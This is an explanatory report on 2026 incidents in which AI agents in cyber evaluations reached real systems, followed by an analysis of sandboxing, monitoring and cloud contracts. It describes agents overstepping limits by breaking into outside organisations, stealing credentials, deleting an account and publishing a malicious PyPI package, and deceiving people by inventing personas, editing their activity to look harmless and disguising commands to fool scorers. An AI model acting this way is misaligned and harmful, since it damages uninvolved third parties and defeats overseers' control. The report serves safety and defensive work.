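By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to an OpenAI announcement reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This figure comes from a broad review of OpenAI's training and testing, so it doesn't show how many organisations agents reached during the Hugging Face attack.

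In a July update, OpenAI (2026) gave a much smaller number for that attack: four accounts on four other services. Agents used one account as a relay, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. According to Quartz (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. OpenAI's description of the relay fits the application on Modal. Agents also used public tools such as text-sharing and screenshot websites, but OpenAI says they did not break into those services or anyone's account on them.

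The wider count includes incidents of very different severity. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI notice, lists cases in which agents got around access controls or used exposed credentials. It also lists "agent spam", OpenAI's term for unwanted posts on other people's websites that may need cleaning up. OpenAI said it was first notifying organisations whose security controls its models might have bypassed, or whose services they had disrupted or otherwise harmed. In an update, it added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

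OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case it has found, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). When OpenAI announced that it had alerted over 100 organisations, it was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and had said the review could take months, so the number may have risen since.

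## What can go wrong when an outside company runs the test?

AI developers often use an evaluation vendor, an outside company that builds or runs test environments for them. The developer has to trust what the vendor tells it about the environment, and the vendor has to trust what the developer tells it about the model. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had attacked real organisations from environments built by the vendor Irregular. Neither company had known those environments were online.

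### One company's prompt, another company's network

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular built the fictional companies and their networks. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

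Neither company has explained what the misunderstanding was. Anthropic also calls the open connection a misconfiguration, which would mean the vendor set up the network wrongly by its own standards, whereas a misunderstanding can happen when the vendor sets it up as intended but the customer expects something else. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular plans to agree each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers in future, which suggests that they had not always done so.

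Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape and the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. It paused its cyber tests on the first day of the review and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the attacks.

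### What the models did to outsiders

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The table combines its July report with its fuller September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | 1 | Administrator access to a third party's machine, stolen credentials, changed settings, one person's private information read | The model used up its allowance of text |
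| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of one company's live data; in one run, a deleted user account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A malicious package that ran on 15 systems, and access to a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | A scan of about 9,000 targets and a break-in at one company | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

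The July report did not mention the deleted account, but it called the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects. The company in that incident was involved by accident, because Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real domain and Irregular's usual background check had missed the match.

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after its intended task stalled. Opus 4.7 had attacked the proper target for most of its session without finding the flag. The research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It then tried to end the run, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times.

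Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because it overlooked some of the runs that had internet access. The company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records. Staff found the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A reviewer has to know which environments were online to decide which runs to examine, and the companies had been wrong about that.

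Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much stronger evidence than the July review, although it depends on one Anthropic model recognising bad behaviour by others. The January date means that about seven months passed between the first known attack and its discovery.

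### When test code becomes someone else's dependency

The Mythos 5 incident spread further than the others because the model published its code. During the exercise, it read instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it.

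The registry was real. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

During the test, Mythos 5 published a hostile package to PyPI, where for most of an hour anyone could have installed it as third-party code. Testers usually worry about the reverse, a hostile package coming in from a registry. The security company had no connection with Anthropic, Irregular or the fictional target, and Mythos 5 had no information that the company existed when it published the package. Stopping the run would not have helped, because the package would have stayed on PyPI until someone removed it.

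The scanner's job was to run untrusted code, yet it held a credential that gave access to a live system. Testers should recognise this kind of failure. The other 14 systems ran the same package, and Anthropic reports no further access through them.

### No isolation technology had to fail

OpenAI's agents needed zero-days in the package mirror to get onto the internet and into Hugging Face, whereas Claude used connections that were already open. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, and Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that let it out. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 went through machines in the exercise that were online.

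Stronger isolation between the sandbox and its host would have made no difference in these cases. A tester also can't rely on checking the agent's own machine, because that would have revealed only the direct connection.

Anthropic says that once outside, the models broke in using basic techniques against weak passwords and services that required no login. News coverage nevertheless described the incidents as escapes, as in CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The article also applies the phrase "human oversight" to the incidents as a whole, although Irregular had used it only about the choice of the company name.

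### One vendor's mistake reached several developers

Irregular had used its environments to test other companies' models too. On 29 July it notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real site from one of these environments. Meta confirmed an incident of its own the following week. Irregular's spokesperson called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but this does not show that any Google model was involved.

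A vendor is a shared dependency, like the package mirror inside OpenAI. Several developers' models attacked the same real domain because they all took the same exercise. While inside the company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents left.

Irregular's account is narrower than Anthropic's. It traces the issue to a single test scenario and mainly discusses the company with the matching name. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario and the January case came from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular may mean that one underlying setting affected them all, but it does not explain how the PyPI package fits its description.

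Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The low rate helps explain why nobody noticed them. But Irregular runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, so the low rate gives outsiders little protection. The company usually has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, and the Claude runs that caused harm each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so staff would have had little time to read the records before the results were due.

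### The test with the internet left on deliberately

AISI's incident began with a decision to give agents internet access. AISI is a government body, but developers depend on it much as they would on a commercial vendor when they hand over a model with its filters off. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The 122 runs produced 19 unsanctioned actions.

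Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two in 35. Most of the 17 came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, which makes the gap look less decisive. The agent invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

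Agents also influenced one another through GitHub, the website that hosted the project. One left accounts and instructions there, and later agents used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that a competing developer's agent had left in public, in a test that neither developer was running.

AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. OpenAI learned of its model's part in the incident on 3 August.

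The prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it included no rules about what they could do on the internet. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. In its work with Irregular, Anthropic had relied on containment rather than the model's behavior, and considered a test without filters safe as long as it was properly contained.

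### Was the set-up or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they could arguably have mistaken real systems for part of the test. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped on its own.

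A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that operational issues alone did not explain the incidents. The September assessment found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

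The evidence against Mythos 5 comes largely from replaying its run with changes. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. In another experiment, researchers added signs that the system was real, and the share of replies that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before. But telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

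Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but mistakenly assumed that it had permission. When researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it accessed the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts when Anthropic replayed the run from that point. When researchers gave it an approved way to abandon an impossible task, it always used that option soon after losing its target. This small change to the test could have prevented an attack.

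Irregular favours the set-up as an explanation for the incident. It says most leading models would have found the real site easy to exploit, and that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. This is fair as far as ability goes, but the replays give reason to doubt that the models would have behaved alike. At the point where Opus 4.7 found the company, Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, declined to proceed about 82% of the time, compared with about 17% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic cautions that each model produced only one step, and that every model except Opus 4.7 was continuing another model's work.

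AISI's incident is harder to blame on a false claim about the network, because the testers meant the agents to have internet access and AISI lists no such claim among the causes. Mythos 5 still tried to plant malicious code in real software. AISI's faulty task prompts may have pushed some agents toward such behavior, and the institute can't say when its agents understood that they were affecting real people.

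Both explanations hold because they concern different steps. The open connection made the attacks possible, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The models' behaviour determined what happened once the connection was there. Training was partly responsible for that behaviour, and no vendor could have inspected the training. Anthropic had removed some exercises that taught Mythos 5 to accept failure, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the removal a mistake.

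It is less clear how much newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they realise they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the scenario was fake. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but a model may not write down everything it notices.

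METR could help settle the question. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on the access METR researchers had received to internal systems. AISI also intends to have METR review its case. METR does not appear to have published findings on either. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a separate, fairly light exercise based only on that report. METR also runs its own agent tests, and said in August that a first scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

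### What each side needed to verify

| Fact to establish before the run | Who could have checked it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines and credentials can reach the internet | The vendor, from every machine in the exercise; the developer, before telling the model it was offline | Claude models reached real organisations in seven runs |
| Whether a fictional name belongs to someone real | The vendor, before every run, because people keep registering new domains | Several developers' models attacked the same site |
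| Whether the task stays solvable for the whole run | Both, since one side may set the target's lifetime and the other the length of the run | The research model went looking for a target that had shut down |
| Whether the agent can give up | The developer, in its harness | The early Opus 4.6 failed to end its run |
| What the agent may touch | Whoever writes the prompt, using the vendor's list of systems | Opus 4.7 took a real company for part of the exercise |
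| Who watches the run, and whom they must tell | Both | Anthropic discovered the January attack in August |

Neither company is clearly responsible for some of these checks. Irregular says the instructions for its exercise gave the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because telling an agent where a target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. A vendor could think such a prompt made the limits clear, while the developer assumed the sealed network made limits unnecessary.

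The first check matters most, because Anthropic repeated the vendor's mistake to the model as fact. Before Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, someone at either company could have tried to open an outside web page from each machine in the exercise, using every credential the agent might find there.

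## Which safeguards would have stopped these failures?

A tester could respond to these failures by renting whole machines, using microVMs, closing the network, giving each run its own credentials, or using a monitor that can stop a run. Each safeguard blocks only some of the routes an agent might take.

The table lists how each of the five safeguards, used separately, would have affected six of the failures. The answers assume that whoever ran the relevant system had set the safeguard up properly. For Azurescape that means Microsoft, and for the Hugging Face workers it could be either OpenAI or Hugging Face. "Yes" means the safeguard alone would have prevented the failure or ended it before serious harm, and "partly" means it would have limited the damage. A question mark means the published record leaves real doubt.

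| Failure | Dedicated machines | MicroVMs | No outbound route | Separate credentials for each run | Live monitoring with power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror that let OpenAI's agents onto the internet | No | No | Yes | No | Yes (?) |
| Known kernel flaw on the mirror's host | No | Yes | Partly (?) | No | Yes (?) |
| Open application on Modal | No | No | Yes | No | Yes (?) |
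| Hugging Face's dataset workers | No | Partly (?) | Yes | Partly | Yes (?) |
| Vendor's open network | No | No | Yes | No | Yes (?) |
| Azurescape | No (?) | No | No (?) | Partly | Unknown |

### Would dedicated machines have prevented the 2026 incidents?

Running the agents on private machines would not have stopped these failures, because they could have sent the same traffic from there. No agent in the published incidents reached an outsider by breaking into hardware shared with another customer. OpenAI ran the package mirror for its own workloads, and Modal's separation between customers held. Agents entered Hugging Face through datasets that any user could upload, and in the vendor's tests Claude used connections that were already open.

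The kernel flaw gave agents control of a machine in OpenAI's own cluster, and from there they got further into OpenAI's systems, not into another customer's. In Azurescape, each customer already had a separate virtual machine, but the stolen token worked across the whole cluster. A private physical machine in the same cluster would therefore have made no difference, but a private cluster with its own control plane probably would have helped.

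Dedicated machines still limit the damage from a hypervisor escape, because an agent that broke out would find only the tester's own workloads on the host. Attackers were exploiting VMware flaws that allow such escapes in 2025. Nobody has reported an agent breaking a cloud provider's hypervisor, but OpenAI's agents twice gained root on the virtual machine beneath a sandbox and found several zero-days in the mirror's software. Dedicated machines also prevent side channels between the tester's work and other customers' work on the same processor or GPU.

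With dedicated machines, the tester pays for idle capacity and may have to maintain more of the software itself. Its own runs can still attack one another. Dedicated machines make most sense for tests that measure sandbox escapes or need a GPU. A tester who can make only one improvement should close the network.

### Where microVMs would have helped

The escape of 19 July is the strongest argument for microVMs. If the mirror's container had been in a microVM, the known kernel flaw would have given agents control of only the microVM's own kernel. But moving only the agents' sandboxes into microVMs would have left the mirror's host as exposed as before. Installing the fix for the kernel flaw would also have stopped the escape.

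Test results also support putting a second boundary around containers. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported results from 18 escape scenarios, each set in a container inside a hardened virtual machine. Models often broke out of containers with common configuration mistakes. The largest models also solved some scenarios that needed several steps, but none solved the hardest, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a previously disclosed weakness, and most such weaknesses would not get an agent out of the surrounding virtual machine. But models have improved since March, and they succeeded more often in AISI's tests when given more compute. The results give less assurance about agents that find new flaws in the hypervisor.

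A microVM might have slowed the agents at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would also have had to remove the cluster access they used to gain root beneath a worker. OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw at that step. A stronger sandbox would not have helped with the mirror's internet connection, the application on Modal or the vendor's network, because the agents left through permitted connections.

### Closing every route out

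If the sandboxes had had no route to the internet, agents could not have reached Hugging Face, the real companies in the vendor's tests or Modal's customer. This safeguard must also block indirect routes, so a sandbox must not be able to reach any system that can reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection on 9 July but did not block its route through the mirror.

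A tester can keep a mirror under this rule by filling it with approved packages and then disconnecting it. Agents might still take over the mirror and use it to leave each other messages, so disconnecting it would protect outsiders but not the test scores. A closed network would also have made the kernel escape harder, since the agents retrieved a published exploit for that flaw, though they might have managed to write their own. Closing the network would probably not have stopped Azurescape, because a customer's machine needed a connection to the cluster's management software to work.

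METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to its Hawk system, also warns that some model companies offer web search or code execution tools that run on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises testers to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

Anthropic thought it already had this safeguard in the vendor's tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the Meta model in Irregular's tests also exploited a flaw in an outside service. Checking one vendor's connections could therefore have protected outsiders from several developers' models.

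An agent in a closed network can still learn a lot about its operator. In an AISI experiment, researchers blocked all outside access except to the language models and asked an agent to explore. It identified the institute, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the cloud set-up and a timeline of research activity. Some of this came from domain names in configuration files and security certificates. An agent that later found a way out could use this information.

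### What separate credentials would have changed

Separate credentials would have helped responders trace and cut off individual runs, but agents could still have used the parts of the mirror that required no login. OpenAI took a similar step in early July, when it removed the shared credential from new workloads, and agents were back on the internet within days.

The application on Modal could be accessed with either no login or a weak key, so the credentials OpenAI gave its runs were irrelevant. In the vendor's tests, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and separate credentials would not have blocked it.

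Limiting what each credential can access would have helped more on the two shared platforms. In Azurescape, a token valid for only one customer would have blocked the researchers' first route, though they later found another. At Hugging Face, agents needed only an ordinary account to run code on a dataset worker. Narrow, short-lived credentials on each worker would have limited which other systems the agents could reach.

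### Monitoring only helps if someone stops the run

Live monitoring might have cut short all five of the 2026 failures in the table, but only if people had acted on the warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, recognised much of what was happening and let the test continue.

OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning and actions. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is its own judgement in hindsight, and an alert alone was not enough in June. A new rule for staff may matter more. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

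On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC. Under the new rule, staff would have paused the test by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and more than three hours before the kernel escape. They actually began to stop it at 17:37.

For some actions, even 30 minutes is too long. Fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in the hour before PyPI removed it, so a monitor would have had to block the upload itself. Stopping a test also may not stop a program the agent has already started elsewhere, such as in the container on Modal.

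A monitor also needs records that the agent can't change. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale and apparently to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately use. Both findings could be right if the monitors rely on a separate record. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching the agent's code, tools and files from outside its environment. It also suggests planting hidden random values that an honest agent would have no reason to read. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed data it should not have.

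In the Azurescape case, customers could not monitor Microsoft's management systems. It is unclear whether Microsoft's own monitoring would have recognised the misuse of a genuine token.

### Why a second layer may add less than expected

Since any safeguard can fail, testers combine several. A second safeguard adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has to get past both a sandbox and a network gateway, and that each fails in 1% of runs.

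If two layers each fail in 1% of runs and their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01% of runs (1% × 1%). If half of each layer's failures instead come from one shared cause that breaks both at once, that cause occurs in 0.5% of runs. The remaining, independent failures rarely coincide, so the joint rate is about 0.5%, or 50 times the rate for independent layers.

If the chance of a joint failure in one run is p, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs is 1 − (1 − p)^1000.

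| Assumption | Joint failure in one run | At least one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 0.01% | About 10% |
| Half of each layer's failures share one cause | About 0.5% | Over 99% |

OpenAI's mirror was a shared cause of this kind. The network controls made an exception for it, and the separation between runs also depended on it, so agents that could exploit the mirror could get past both.

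The 1,000-run figures also assume that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. OpenAI's agents broke both assumptions by sharing discoveries on their message board, which changed the chance of failure in later runs. After one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server disclose data and another reproduced it, hundreds of agents turned to the same attack.

Sharing also lets agents combine partial successes. One run might get past the sandbox and another past the gateway, and a third could then use both methods. In the extreme case, where every discovery works in every run and reaches the others in time, each layer needs to fail only once in 1,000 runs. If a layer has a 1% chance of failing in each run, the probability that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%, so two layers would almost certainly both be defeated even if they were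 independent. Real sharing is less complete, but a tester who adds a layer without separating the runs may gain very little.

A public website can connect runs as well as a mirror can, as GitHub did in AISI's July test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI began with measures similar to those in the table's third column. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied all outbound traffic from workloads in the affected research environment. It also required those workloads to run in microVMs and cut off their access to the mirror, which it later removed from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that carried out most of the attack.

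OpenAI's longer-term plan bars high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access but lets them use a service that supplies stored copies of web content. OpenAI will have to protect this service as carefully as the mirror, because agents used an earlier web cache to create files on Hugging Face in May. The plan also calls for separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster, so that one failure doesn't open both. OpenAI is adding tripwires to detect intruders and using its own models to look for weaknesses. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

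Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic changed the version it uses in training so that models would not learn to evade the classifier.

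Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to certain practices. By default, a cyber test has no outside connection except to the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. Before starting, the tester also has the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision and checks that the task can be solved. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet, which may be false.

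Instructions can have a large effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often with the instructions and software of its coding product Codex as with simpler research prompts. But Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that security tests shouldn't depend on the model's good behaviour, because they measure its ability to think adversarially. An instruction to stay within limits is worth including because it takes little effort, but the environment still has to contain the model if it ignores the instruction.

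Neither company lists a move to dedicated machines among its changes.

### AISI's scheme for matching isolation to risk

Not every test needs all of these safeguards. AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes, and a tester can choose a different strength on each:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents escape to the machine underneath.
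- **Network:** which outside systems the agent can contact, including the internet.

AISI supplies three add-ons for Inspect to put this into practice. One uses Docker for simple set-ups, another Kubernetes for larger simulated environments, and the third full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Senior staff and technical leads decide case by case what an evaluation needs. The AISI Engineering Playbook, a June 2026 guide to building test infrastructure, follows the same principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

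The test in AISI's own July incident had strong isolation on the host axis, where nothing failed, and almost none on the network axis. According to AISI's incident report, staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The isolation on each axis needs a fresh risk assessment for each new model. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

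AISI's summary of the protocol doesn't mention contact between runs. A tester can cover this contact under the network axis by counting every shared service as an outside system.

### What the safeguards cost

The main drawback of a closed network is that it is less realistic, because the agent can use only what the testers thought to provide. If they leave out something important, they may underestimate the model's ability, and the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks and adding new ones based on recently disclosed flaws. Testers could run both in a closed network, which would keep the tasks current without exposing live systems.

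Stronger isolation can also slow tasks or break them. METR says most tasks run unchanged at its strict level, but some browsers, older 32-bit programs and debugging tools fail on certain systems. In its most restricted microVM setting, a script that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 in an open setting. Most of the delay comes from monitoring, because each program has to wait for the system to record it. The gap disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once, so the slowdown mainly affects work done one step at a time. These microVMs also shut down after moving about 8 gigabytes of data, so testers have to include large files in advance.

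Pauses also delay work. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks, and part of it was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will sometimes halt harmless experiments, especially tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not say how much their changes cost. The largest expense may be staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features as part of a security effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light.

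GPU tests involve the hardest compromise. None of METR's hardened systems gives a sandbox access to a GPU, so testers who need one have to allow an exception and run the part of the task that uses it in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises testers either to use dedicated infrastructure or to compensate by removing internet access, monitoring more closely and having people approve actions.

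## What do compute providers and AI developers owe each other?

When a tester rents computing power, the tester and the provider each control some of the safeguards around an agent. Their contract affects who must fix a flaw, who may stop a test and who pays for damage. The big providers wrote their standard terms for ordinary customers, so those terms don't fully suit agent tests. Large AI developers often negotiate private contracts, which may be more generous or stricter.

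### Where the dividing line falls

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the host's operating system and the virtualization layer that keeps customers apart. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever it runs on top.

A customer that rents a virtual machine from AWS must update the machine's operating system, secure the programs it installs and set the firewall. If an agent exploits an old kernel flaw inside the virtual machine, the customer is responsible for failing to install a fix, but if the agent then breaks the hypervisor, AWS is responsible.

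With managed containers, the provider takes on some of this work. Google Cloud places its managed Kubernetes service in a middle category, where Google handles more of the controls than it does for rented machines. The division depends on the service and which features the customer uses.

With a ready-made sandbox, the provider takes on still more of the responsibility. It usually supplies the kernel, the isolation and the control plane, while the customer supplies the code. Google describes a similar division for services that run small pieces of customer code on demand. But customers are always responsible for their data and for deciding who can access it.

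| Task | Rented virtual machine | Managed containers | Ready-made sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the physical host and hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Provider, or the cloud it rents from |
| Update the kernel that the agent's code uses | Customer | Depends on the service | Provider |
| Update the programs inside | Customer | Customer | Customer, for programs it adds |
| Decide who can connect and what the agent can reach | Customer | Customer | Customer, within the provider's options |

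A sandbox company may itself be a cloud customer. Modal states in its standard contract, the *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026), that it operates no physical servers. A tester using such a company depends on two providers but may have a contract with only one. If the sandbox company rents from AWS, AWS's agreement makes the company responsible for what its users do. AWS could suspend the company's access because of one tester's agent, which might interrupt other customers' work.

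Google acknowledges that the model has weaknesses. It says that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration and that customers struggle to keep up with constantly changing products. It also says the two sides' duties in incident management "aren't easily defined". After an agent misbehaves, the tester may have the agent's commands while the provider has the network records, and neither can reconstruct the incident alone.

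The model also divides duties between only two parties. Agents used a Modal customer's application to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the arrangement between Modal and that customer.

### What the contracts promise

AWS (2026) promises in its customer agreement to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but it provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that the content will be secure. Modal goes somewhat further by promising that its service will do what its documentation describes in all material respects. If Modal breaks this promise, the customer's only remedy under the contract is to have the problem corrected promptly.

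Neither agreement promises that a sandbox will withstand an attack. Both limit what the provider would have to pay, generally to the customer's fees from the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks contract terms, also describes a 12-month limit for Google Cloud, though this is weaker evidence than the contract itself.

Suppose an agent escapes and damages another customer's business. That customer paid the provider $2,000 over the past year and lost $500,000. If its contract limits the provider's liability to 12 months of fees, it could recover at most $2,000 from the provider under that contract, unless the law overrides the limit. It might recover nothing, because AWS and Modal also exclude lost profits.

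The customer's obligations to the provider can be much larger. AWS holds customers responsible for all activity in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. A tester would therefore generally be responsible for what an agent did in its account, even if the agent ignored its instructions. The tester must also cover AWS's losses if outsiders bring claims over the tester's use of the service, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to those payments.

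Modal's customers take on less liability. They must cover claims about intellectual property and violations of law related to their data, and the 12-month limit applies. The same agent incident could therefore cost a tester much more under AWS's standard contract than under Modal's.

The promises to notify customers are also narrow. Modal must tell a customer within 48 hours of learning about a breach that affects the customer's personal data. An escape that exposed only benchmark answers might not require notice. In an alert about the July incident, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises customers to ask cloud and sandbox companies whether the contract requires notice if an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches the customer's environment.

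### What a tester may attack

The four providers agree that customers may not attack other customers. They differ on whether a customer may test the isolation itself.

| Provider | Tests of the customer's own systems | Attempts to break the provider's isolation | Power to stop the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Allowed without approval on listed services | Forbidden | Immediate suspension, with notice, if the customer's use is a security risk to anyone |
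| Google Cloud | No approval rule in its acceptable use policy | Forbidden unless the contract expressly allows them | Suspension or termination for breaking the policy |
| Microsoft Azure | Allowed without approval, under published rules | Encouraged for some shared containers, with strict limits | May interrupt any attack in progress, even a valid test |
| Modal | No specific rule in its standard agreement | No specific rule, but reverse engineering is forbidden | Suspension after notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in an emergency |

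Microsoft is the most welcoming to testers. Its testing rules encourage customers to try to break out of containers on shared services such as Azure Functions, provided that once they succeed, they stop immediately and report the flaw. After breaking out, they may not explore the internal network, collect secrets or run more code.

A human tester can easily follow this rule, but an agent told to retrieve a secret from the host has a strong reason to continue after it escapes, because it hasn't finished its task. To comply, the tester would need software that detects an escape and immediately stops the agent. Instructing the agent to stop would help, but Microsoft's rule makes no exception for an agent that ignores the instruction.

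Microsoft also bans the use of other people's credentials, including publicly leaked ones. The agents that used leaked Hugging Face and GitHub tokens in 2026 did what this kind of rule forbids. In its guide to testing on Azure, Microsoft says the rules also apply to customers who launch tests from Azure against systems elsewhere.

The 2022 text of AWS's *Penetration Testing*, its policy on simulated attacks, lets customers test their own systems on eight listed services, but it doesn't let them test AWS's infrastructure. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* shows that tests on listed services still need no approval in 2026. AWS doesn't allow any customer security tests on Connect Customer.

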